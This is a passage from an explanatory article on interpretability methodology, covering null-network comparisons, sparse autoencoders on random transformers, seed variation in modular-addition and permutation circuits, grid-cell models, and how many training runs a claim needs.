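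The formula adds 1 because the original network counts as one of the $B+1$ networks in the comparison. If the original were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first among 21 would be 1/21. The test therefore keeps false alarms at or below the chosen rate for any number of null networks. More null networks allow smaller p-values and make real differences easier to detect.

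The guarantee covers one test at a time, so an interpreter who tests every layer can still get a false positive from making many comparisons, as in the salmon study. With 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, and meeting that threshold takes at least 239 null networks. The interpreter can use fewer by taking the best score over all layers as the single number $T$, both for the network being tested and for each null network.

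### Comparing effect sizes

A p-value measures how rarely random networks match the result, but not how much better the trained network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three probing experiments that also compare effect sizes, each with 100 null networks.

The first experiment used BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, though the gap between trained and random tended to grow in later layers. This probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, although it may still have done so.

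Another experiment tested whether probes could read each word's part of speech from a network's layers. Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline. The vectors for individual words already contained much of the information, and random layers preserved it.

In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether Pythia-160m, a small open language model, represents geography. They fitted probes to predict places' latitude and longitude from the activations for their names. In the null networks, they kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomized the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Random layers reduced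 this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers gave a higher $R^2$ than random ones.

By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null networks. Random networks of the same design often have similar scores, so even a modest improvement can look enormous when measured in standard deviations. It is best to report the raw difference in $R^2$ or accuracy as well.

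The same paper says interpreters should state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how well the chosen one fits. They should also name the null they used, estimate their uncertainty and state whether the claim is descriptive or causal. Comparison with null networks isn't enough, because a finding can beat every null while other explanations fit just as well. Exhaustive searches of toy networks, for example, have found many incompatible circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. In that case, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations instead of picking one.

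### Which null to use

Each kind of null keeps only some properties of the original network, so the choice of null determines what it means if the original scores better.

| Null | What it keeps | What a better score from the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the original initialization | Architecture and starting weights | Training changed the result |
| New random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Architecture and the typical size of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, and not only their size |
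| The same, with trained embeddings kept | What the model learned about single tokens | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers re-initialized | All other trained weights | That block contributes to the result |
| Activations randomly rotated | Distances, angles and anything a linear probe can read | The result depends on particular axes |
| Labels shuffled in the analysis | The network and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |
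| A network trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training procedure | The result depends on the real relation between inputs and labels |
| Inputs replaced by noise | All or most trained weights | The result depends on structure in the inputs |
| A network trained on another task | Architecture and training procedure | The result is specific to the task |

The right null depends on the claim being tested. Rotating the activations leaves a linear probe's accuracy essentially unchanged, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, so this null cannot test a probing result. It does suit the claim that individual coordinates are special, because rotation mixes the coordinates.

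Shuffling labels often makes the test too easy. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations, such as those for heat or waves. They looked for directions in the networks that follow a physical quantity across space and time. Shuffling the quantity's values among the points destroyed its smoothness, and the directions followed every real quantity much more closely than its shuffled version. But even an untrained network computes smooth functions of space and time, so this showed only that the quantities were smooth.

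Two older checks apply to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed recomputing the maps after randomizing the network's weights, and also after training a network on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a map should change in both cases. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the check with random weights. A method needs to pass both checks, but it can pass them and still be useless in practice.

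Researchers still use the weight test, often randomizing layers one after another from the output back to the input. A "fully randomized" network may still contain trained weights. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the image transformer keeps its trained normalization layers, position embeddings, and query, key and value weights even at the last stage. If a saliency map stays the same at that stage, the trained parts might be responsible.

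The other older check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced for probes in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorized them itself. A convincing probe does much better on the property being studied than on the random labels.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

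The best-known null experiment on language models is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released the starting weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five variants:

- the ordinary trained model
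- the model at its original initialization, called Step-0
- a model whose weights, including the embeddings, were random but matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control with trained weights, in which fresh random noise replaced the embedding at every occurrence of a token

Heap and colleagues then measured auto-interpretability, which tests whether a language model can describe what activates an SAE feature. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters read examples of text that activated the feature and wrote a short explanation. Then, in a test called fuzzing, it saw examples with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the judgements by AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked example gets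 a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The scores matched less closely in small models, and in the 70-million-parameter model the random networks scored lower than the trained one. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that auto-interpretability separated trained networks from random ones. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar for trained and random networks too. The results held when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the SAEs' size and sparsity.

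The networks with matched weight statistics resembled the trained model more closely than Step-0, the original initialization, did, especially in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. A study that used only Step-0 for comparison might therefore have attributed a difference to learning when it came partly from the size of the weights.

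The SAE features from the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. One feature from layer 24 of a random network was explained as nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, which sounds like an abstract concept, but in all three of its top examples it was active only on the token "tasks". By contrast, a feature from layer 8 of the trained model was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

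To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

with the logarithm to base 2 giving the answer in bits. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers.

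High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Its features were active on a jumble of tokens that no explanation fitted. Only the trained model had features that were both active on many different tokens and easy to explain. In the random networks, features active on more tokens were generally harder to explain. This difference was not visible in the average interpretability score, because a feature for one word could score as high as a feature for an idea.

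Another measure separates trained from random networks by their computation instead of their activations. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, with a training objective that also encouraged each output feature to depend on few input features. They measured that dependence with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian became much sparser in trained Pythia models than in models with re-randomized weights. Farnik and colleagues call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that training gives the computation between features a structure that random weights lack.

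### Random parts inside the tool

A null can also replace part of the interpreter's tool and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs for the trained language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest as usual. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

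The best of these baselines did about as well as ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test replaces a token's SAE features with those of another token. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

The table gives detailed results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Where Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random starting direction, the table shows results for the kind they used in their main comparison.

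| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder therefore had considerable room to learn, and its encoder could learn freely too. With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score fell to 0.55.

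Korznikov and colleagues reply that a random starting direction has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any particular feature. That is true, but a direction might be useful at a similarity of 0.6. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score dropped only to 0.68, which supports their view that the test doesn't require well-learned directions. In layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test barely distinguished good SAEs from bad ones there.

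They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well using directions other than the ones that produced them.

These experiments randomized parts of the SAE, while Gemma itself had been trained normally, so its learned structure was there to find. When a partly random SAE scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence that the trained SAE found that structure. An SAE's features can also depend on the random weights it starts from. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in one large SAE for Llama 3 8B were found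 again with another seed.

A finding about a network can hold even when the tool used to measure it does no better than a random one. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers, shifts a model's activations far more than ordinary variation between training runs does. The researchers measured this shift using graphs built from SAE features, then repeated the measurement with random directions in place of the trained encoder. The shift was 15.9 standard deviations with the trained SAE and 16.4 with the random directions. The effect evidently did not depend on what the SAE had learned, which makes it more credible as a fact about the network but also means it cannot support claims about what particular SAE features mean.

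### What a random network can compute

A tool may still be working correctly when it produces the same result on a random network as on a trained one. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a kind of computation, because it transforms its inputs consistently. If the inputs have sparse structure, the activations may keep it, and an SAE that finds this structure is correctly detecting a property of the activations.

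A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an input vector $x$ combines a few active features from a long list, so that $x = Dz$, where $z$ has mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE could in principle recover them from either the input or the output. This explanation suits language because any given word is absent from most sentences. It may suit chess less well, since a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces need not be rare. In an earlier study of chess transformers, SAEs did find considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

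Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, sparse inputs and Gaussian noise, through a small untrained network with a nonlinear layer and trained SAEs on the outputs. The outputs from sparse inputs were only slightly easier to describe with a few features than the outputs from noise, although the inputs had differed much more. They saw a similar increase in apparent sparsity with word vectors. They don't know whether their results with Pythia come more from structure that the random network preserves or from structure that it creates.

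In either case, the features an SAE finds in a random network are not learned computations. A feature for the word "tasks" can accurately describe the activations without being evidence of anything the model learned. But if the feature's structure came from the text itself, it would be wrong to call it an analysis artifact. The null experiment shows only that the feature can appear without training.

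A trained network can also score no better than the null networks because the property is too easy to compute. Patil and colleagues trained a network to solve the heat equation to within 0.1% error. Probes recovered the solution's shape and slope almost perfectly from this network and also from every null network, because the solution is a smooth bump that almost any network can represent. The probes therefore could not show that the trained network had learned its task.

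### Training or the task

A structure that appears in trained networks but not in random ones comes at least partly from training, but not necessarily from the task. For example, Elhage and colleagues studied outlier dimensions in the residual stream. Random initialization gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, so these outliers would easily stand out in a comparison with a random network, yet their suspected cause is the Adam optimizer. A random network lacks the effects of both the task and the training procedure, so a difference from it cannot show whether a structure is a learned computation or a training artifact.

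Patil and colleagues took a step towards separating training artifacts from learned computation by including networks trained on other tasks among their nulls. For each new equation, they used five untrained networks and 18 that had learned other equations with the same architecture and training procedure. Any structure that the procedure creates regardless of the equation should also appear in those 18. The network trained on the new equation had to exceed the 95th percentile of all 23 nulls.

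Patil and colleagues looked for the separate terms of each equation, since a network has to balance these terms to solve it. For the Burgers equation, which describes a wave that steepens while diffusion smooths it out, a linear probe on the last hidden layer recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.99, compared with 0.15 at the null's 95th percentile. They had fixed their predictions and thresholds before training networks on three new equations, and 23 of 24 individual checks succeeded. As a negative control, they had also predicted that the size of the solution would not clearly beat the null, since any network can represent it, and this prediction held.

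Some of the terms might have been readable only because the last layer contains the network's answer, so the researchers tried to predict them from the answer and the position in space and time alone. For the terms that describe how the wave moves, this gave an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.96, so the answer could account for much of the result. For the diffusion terms, it gave only 0.36 to 0.70, compared with about 0.99 from the hidden layer. The comparison is rough because the hidden-layer probe had more inputs, but it suggests that the hidden layer holds information about diffusion beyond what is in the answer.

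Even a null trained on other tasks has limits. Networks trained on a very fast-moving wave failed to solve their equation, with a relative error of 0.98, yet their best SAE features beat the null for all four quantities that Patil and colleagues tested. Task-specific structure can therefore appear in a network that performs the task badly. A structure can also depend on both the task and the training procedure. If Adam aligns a learned feature with a single coordinate axis, networks trained on other tasks will lack that feature, so comparing against them will not reveal that Adam caused the alignment. Detecting that requires keeping the task and changing the training procedure.

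## Retrain from other seeds and with other settings

The training procedure may still determine the form of a structure that appears only in trained networks, so the next test is to change part of the procedure and retrain. The simplest change is a new seed. If the structure moves or disappears under a new seed, its position or presence was due to chance. If it returns, it may be part of how the network solves the task, or it may come from a setting that all the runs shared.

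### How far training moves the weights

Starting weights matter most when training hardly changes them. For example, suppose a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, has to learn to output 1. Its output is $ab - a_0b_0$, where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting values, so the output begins at zero. If both weights start at 10, each needs to grow only about 0.5%, to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold, to 1.005.

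Something similar happens in large networks. When the starting weights $\theta_0$ are large, small adjustments are enough to fit the data, and the output is almost linear in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient at $\theta_0$ then acts as a fixed set of random features, and training only determines how to combine them. Theorists call this the lazy regime and contrast it with feature learning, in which the hidden layers change substantially. In a lazily trained network, a neuron that responds selectively to some input probably did so before training. Anyone with the starting weights can check by comparing the neuron's responses before and after training.

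A single run can pass from one regime to the other. Several studies cited in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use this shift to explain grokking, the sudden improvement on new examples that some networks show long after they have memorized their training data.

### Modular addition from different starting weights

Even when the weights move a long way, their starting values can determine where they end up. The best-studied case is modular addition, where the network must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. In the usual Fourier solution, the network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ with $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the points go around the circle as $a$ runs through all its values. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that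 found this circular structure.

He et al. trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Before training, each neuron's input weights, read across the 23 numbers, mixed all 11 possible frequencies. After training, they followed a single cosine wave, and the neuron's output weights followed a wave of the same frequency. This pattern appeared in every run, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. Each neuron's final frequency depended on its random starting weights.

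To explain this, He and colleagues followed each frequency separately in a simplified network with small starting weights. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be the phases of a neuron's input and output waves, meaning how far each wave is shifted. The waves grow at a rate proportional to $\cos(2\phi-\psi)$, so a frequency grows fastest if its output phase starts near twice its input phase. Growth also speeds up as the waves get larger. If we assume that the phases already match and that the input and output waves grow in proportion, the size $\alpha$ of a wave follows

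$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = c\,\alpha^2, \qquad \alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - c\,\alpha_0 t}$$

Suppose one frequency starts at 0.012 and another at 0.010. By the time the larger reaches 1, the smaller has reached only 0.057, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.2 to about 18.

The set of frequencies can vary because the task doesn't require any particular one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, model the network's score for a candidate answer $c$ as a sum of waves:

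$$h(c) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_l}{n}(c-a-b)\right)$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the network's frequencies. Every wave equals 1 at the correct answer, while at wrong answers the waves tend to cancel. They proved that, with probability at least $\rho$, randomly chosen frequencies separate the correct answer from all others by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

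With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine are enough for a modulus of 5,900. Most small sets of frequencies therefore work, and the seed can determine which set a network learns.

The number of frequencies depends on the architecture as well as the task. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every possible frequency, about $n/2$ of them. When McCracken and colleagues added another layer or trainable embeddings, the networks learned only a few frequencies. They don't know why.

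### Clocks and pizzas

The algorithm may also depend on the settings. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to add numbers placed on a circle. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplying quantities derived from the two inputs, which an attention layer can do. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points. On a 12-hour dial, the average of the points for 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half their sum. But the average of the points for 12 and 6 is the centre of the dial, which has no direction.

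In general, the average lies closer to the centre the further apart the two inputs are on the circle. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas on a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform. When they kept one circle of the embeddings at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle could handle pairs of numbers that another could not.

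They then varied the network's width together with its attention rate, which blends uniform attention (0) with learned attention (1). Networks switched from pizzas to clocks as the attention rate increased, but wider networks needed a higher rate to switch. Varying the attention rate at a single width would have revealed a sharp boundary, but not that it moves with width.

Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples, only 34.31% had circular embeddings, and in deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. However, the test for circularity required each of the first four principal components to be almost entirely a wave of one frequency. Principal component analysis can mix two circles that carry equal variance, so the test may have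 rejected some networks that did use circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They took one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published, and analyzed all the neurons of one frequency as a group. In both networks, more than 99% of the variance in the first-layer neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions, where the points formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle.

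Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. To compare architectures, they measured the distance between the distributions of these pairs, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The distance was 0.024 between networks with uniform and learned attention, and 0.097 between networks with uniform attention and networks with no attention layer. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant, so significance alone would have been a poor test of whether the difference mattered. They conclude that a true clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

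Giving the network the two embeddings side by side, instead of adding them together, had a larger effect. The points then formed a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. The disc is a projection of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both shapes as versions of one solution.

Zhong and colleagues had nevertheless measured real differences between their two examples. The gradients with respect to the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network but only 33% in the clock network. The dispute is partly about how much two networks must share before we say they run the same algorithm. On the evidence so far, the claim that networks solve the task by combining waves holds across seeds and types of attention much better than the claim that they add angles in the attention layer.

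### The same test on permutations

Modular addition is the simplest of a family of tasks in which a network learns the multiplication table of a mathematical group. A harder task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a set-up in which the network trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs and must predict the products of the rest. A seed can also determine which pairs the network trains on.

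*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the matrices and select the answer whose matrix matches the product. A suitable set of matrices is called a representation. A group has several basic representations, which play the same role here as frequencies do in modular addition. Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two representations, typically a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional one, but some learned different ones or more than two. No run learned the six-dimensional representation.

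Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of solution in networks trained on seven groups, with four seeds for each group. They called this weak universality, meaning that all the networks learn circuits from one family, but which circuits each network learns is somewhat arbitrary. Under strong universality, every network would learn the same circuits.

The networks also learned one of the group's two four-dimensional representations more often than the other, which the task does not obviously explain. The two are similarly complex, and the one learned less often performs better for weights of a given size. This pattern recurs across seeds, so it isn't an accident of one initialization, but it could still come from the optimizer or the distribution of starting weights.

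Later work disputed the algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on the same problem and found that they divide the rearrangements into blocks, called cosets, based on smaller groups inside the large one. McCracken and colleagues agree, and argue that networks for modular addition use an approximate version of the same method.

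Chughtai and colleagues also tested their interpretation with an ablation. In their main network, removing the directions for the product of the four-dimensional matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, but this doesn't show which of the two algorithms uses those directions. Repeating the same analysis on 50 networks tests whether its result recurs, but a mistaken interpretation can recur too.

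### Neurons that share features by accident

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than neurons, so some neurons must represent more than one. Lecomte et al. showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that it can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes give two features their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. Noise in the neurons can have this effect, and so can regularization, a penalty that encourages few neurons to be active. Their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, notes that both explanations can be true at once.

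We can estimate how often such accidents happen. Suppose each of $d$ features ends up on whichever of $m$ neurons it was most strongly connected to at the start, and that each neuron is equally likely. The expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron is

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons have no feature. With 10,000 neurons, it gives about one pair in every two networks.

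This suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. If a shortage of neurons is the only cause, sharing should stop once the network has a neuron for every feature. Accidental sharing should decline gradually as the network gets wider, and the features that share a neuron should change with the seed. That change alone doesn't show that the sharing is accidental, because a network short of neurons could also pair its features differently each time.

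The simple estimate ignores the errors that sharing a neuron can cause. If two features never occur together, a network may be able to represent both on one neuron without errors, for example when one drives the neuron up and the other drives it down. If they often occur together, sharing causes mistakes, and training would probably separate them. Results from toy data in which only one feature appears at a time may therefore overstate the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Lecomte et al. established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. It also warns that mixed responses alone are not enough to identify their cause.

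### Circuits in language models

Language models are expensive to train, so researchers have few sets of runs that differ only in their seed. The best known is PolyPythias, which Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025. They retrained five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each. Apart from a few outlier runs, the models developed very similarly in their benchmark scores and in the linguistic information that probes could read from them. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data, so either could cause a difference between two runs.

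Models that develop similarly can still use different parts for the same job. In 2025, Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott found that the attention heads that distinguish word senses change layers from seed to seed. Biderman and colleagues also cite work on models close to acquiring an ability, where random variation split the runs into clusters that generalized differently and had different internal mechanisms. The average over such runs may not describe any actual network, so it is better to report each run's result.

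More evidence comes from models of different sizes. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". According to the summary in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), Pythia models of every size used the same kind of circuit, though larger models needed more components for it, and GPT-2 models used a different kind.

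Sun and Toneva developed a way to check whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They altered parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and compared the internal representations of the resulting variants. The score is 1 if a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

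They first tried this on small transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They had 100 versions of each of six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the sentences about John and Mary, the averages within the two families of language models were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13.

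These scores agree with the earlier circuit analysis, but they aren't fully independent of it, because Sun and Toneva used its circuits to decide which parts they could alter. Pythia and GPT-2 also differ in their training data and details of their architecture, so the comparison cannot show why their circuits differ. Models within a family share most of these choices, which may partly explain why they agree.

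Claims about the kind of circuit are therefore more likely to hold across training runs than claims about a particular head. The claim "Some heads in the later layers copy the name that appeared only once" could be true of many models, and researchers can test it by retraining from other seeds.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Interpreters can also retrain the tool, such as an SAE, from a new seed. The language model stays the same, so any difference in the features comes from the SAE. This retraining tests for analysis artifacts, not training artifacts.

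Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of the features met this standard. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of features still appeared in just one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature with a clear explanation may still not appear in another SAE.

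Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred in either almost all of them or almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and probably also because they used smaller SAEs. Paulo and Belrose had found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features.

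The features that seldom recurred contributed less to the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to fragments of words. To allow for the difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the predictions much more.

The unstable features still covered nearly the same subspace in every SAE. This can happen when a model stores something in a plane, because many pairs of axes describe that plane equally well and each SAE may learn a different pair. In that case the plane is a finding about the model, while the choice of axes is an analysis artifact.

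### Grid cells and the encoding of the target

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about which settings matter. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal passes through any of a set of places arranged in a triangular lattice. They may help the animal with path integration, which means tracking its position by adding up its movements. From 2018 onward, several groups trained recurrent networks to do path integration and found units with grid-like responses. Some took this as evidence that grid cells exist because they are a good solution to that task.

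In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how robust the result was by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended critically on how the experimenters encoded the correct position. Lattices did not form in networks trained to output coordinates, or in networks whose target units were each active in a simple Gaussian bump around one place.

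Lattices appeared when each target unit was active near its preferred place and suppressed in a ring around it, but only for some widths of this pattern. The width determined the spacing of the lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the lattices came from the experimenters' choices and not from path integration.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built one of the earlier models, replied later that year. They argued that their published theory already predicted which networks would form grids and which would not, and that the new results matched it. According to the theory, a network favours the spatial waves that are strongest in its targets. A Gaussian bump is strongest at the longest wavelengths, which do not produce a lattice. For a bump of width $\sigma_1$ with a suppressive surround of width $\sigma_2$, the strength of a wave with wavenumber $k$ (which is $2\pi$ divided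 by its wavelength) is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

This is zero at $k=0$ and largest at

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}}$$

If $\sigma_2^2 = 2\sigma_1^2$, the favoured wavelength is about 5.3 times $\sigma_1$. The theory also requires the units' activity to be non-negative, which favours combining three waves at 60 degrees to one another to form a triangular lattice.

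The calculation supports part of each side's case. Sorscher and colleagues are right that the grids are predictable and not the result of a few lucky runs. Few networks in the sweep had grids partly because many of its settings fell outside the range where the theory predicts them, so that share doesn't measure how likely grids are in general. But Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the targets determine the result, since doubling $\sigma_1$ doubles the wavelength. They also argued that real place cells, the neurons these targets imitate, vary in width and often respond to several places, and that adding such variation to the targets removed the grids.

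Whether the grids count as a training artifact depends on how we define the task. If the task is to know one's position, the encoding of the target is part of the training procedure, and the grids would count as an artifact because they depend on it. If the task is to reproduce the activity of a particular population of place cells, the encoding is part of the task, and the grids may be a learned computation. We cannot tell from the networks which description fits the brain.

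The theory also shows why experimenters should vary settings together. Suppose they start with Gaussian targets and units that can have negative activity. Changing only the targets gives periodic patterns but no preference for triangular ones, and changing only the units gives no lattice. They could wrongly conclude that neither setting matters to triangular grids, which need both changes.

### How many seeds a claim needs

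Suppose a structure appears in a fraction $r$ of all possible runs. The chance that it appears in all of $n$ independent runs is $r^n$. If an interpreter sees it in every run, the lowest value of $r$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which $r^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$r_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all showing the structure | Lowest plausible rate of recurrence |
|---|---|
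| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Chughtai and colleagues used four seeds for each of their seven groups, so finding a structure in all four runs is still compatible with its being missing from half of all runs. PolyPythias provides at most ten runs for one model size. Finding the structure in all ten supports saying that it "usually" appears, but not "almost always". If one of the ten lacks it, the lowest plausible rate drops from 74% to 61%.

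The same reasoning applies to structures that never appear. None of the 50 networks trained on rearrangements learned the six-dimensional representation, but up to 5.8% of all such networks might. Seven or eight runs would be too few to show that a solution is rare, because one that appears in a third of all runs would still be absent from a sample that small about 5% of the time.

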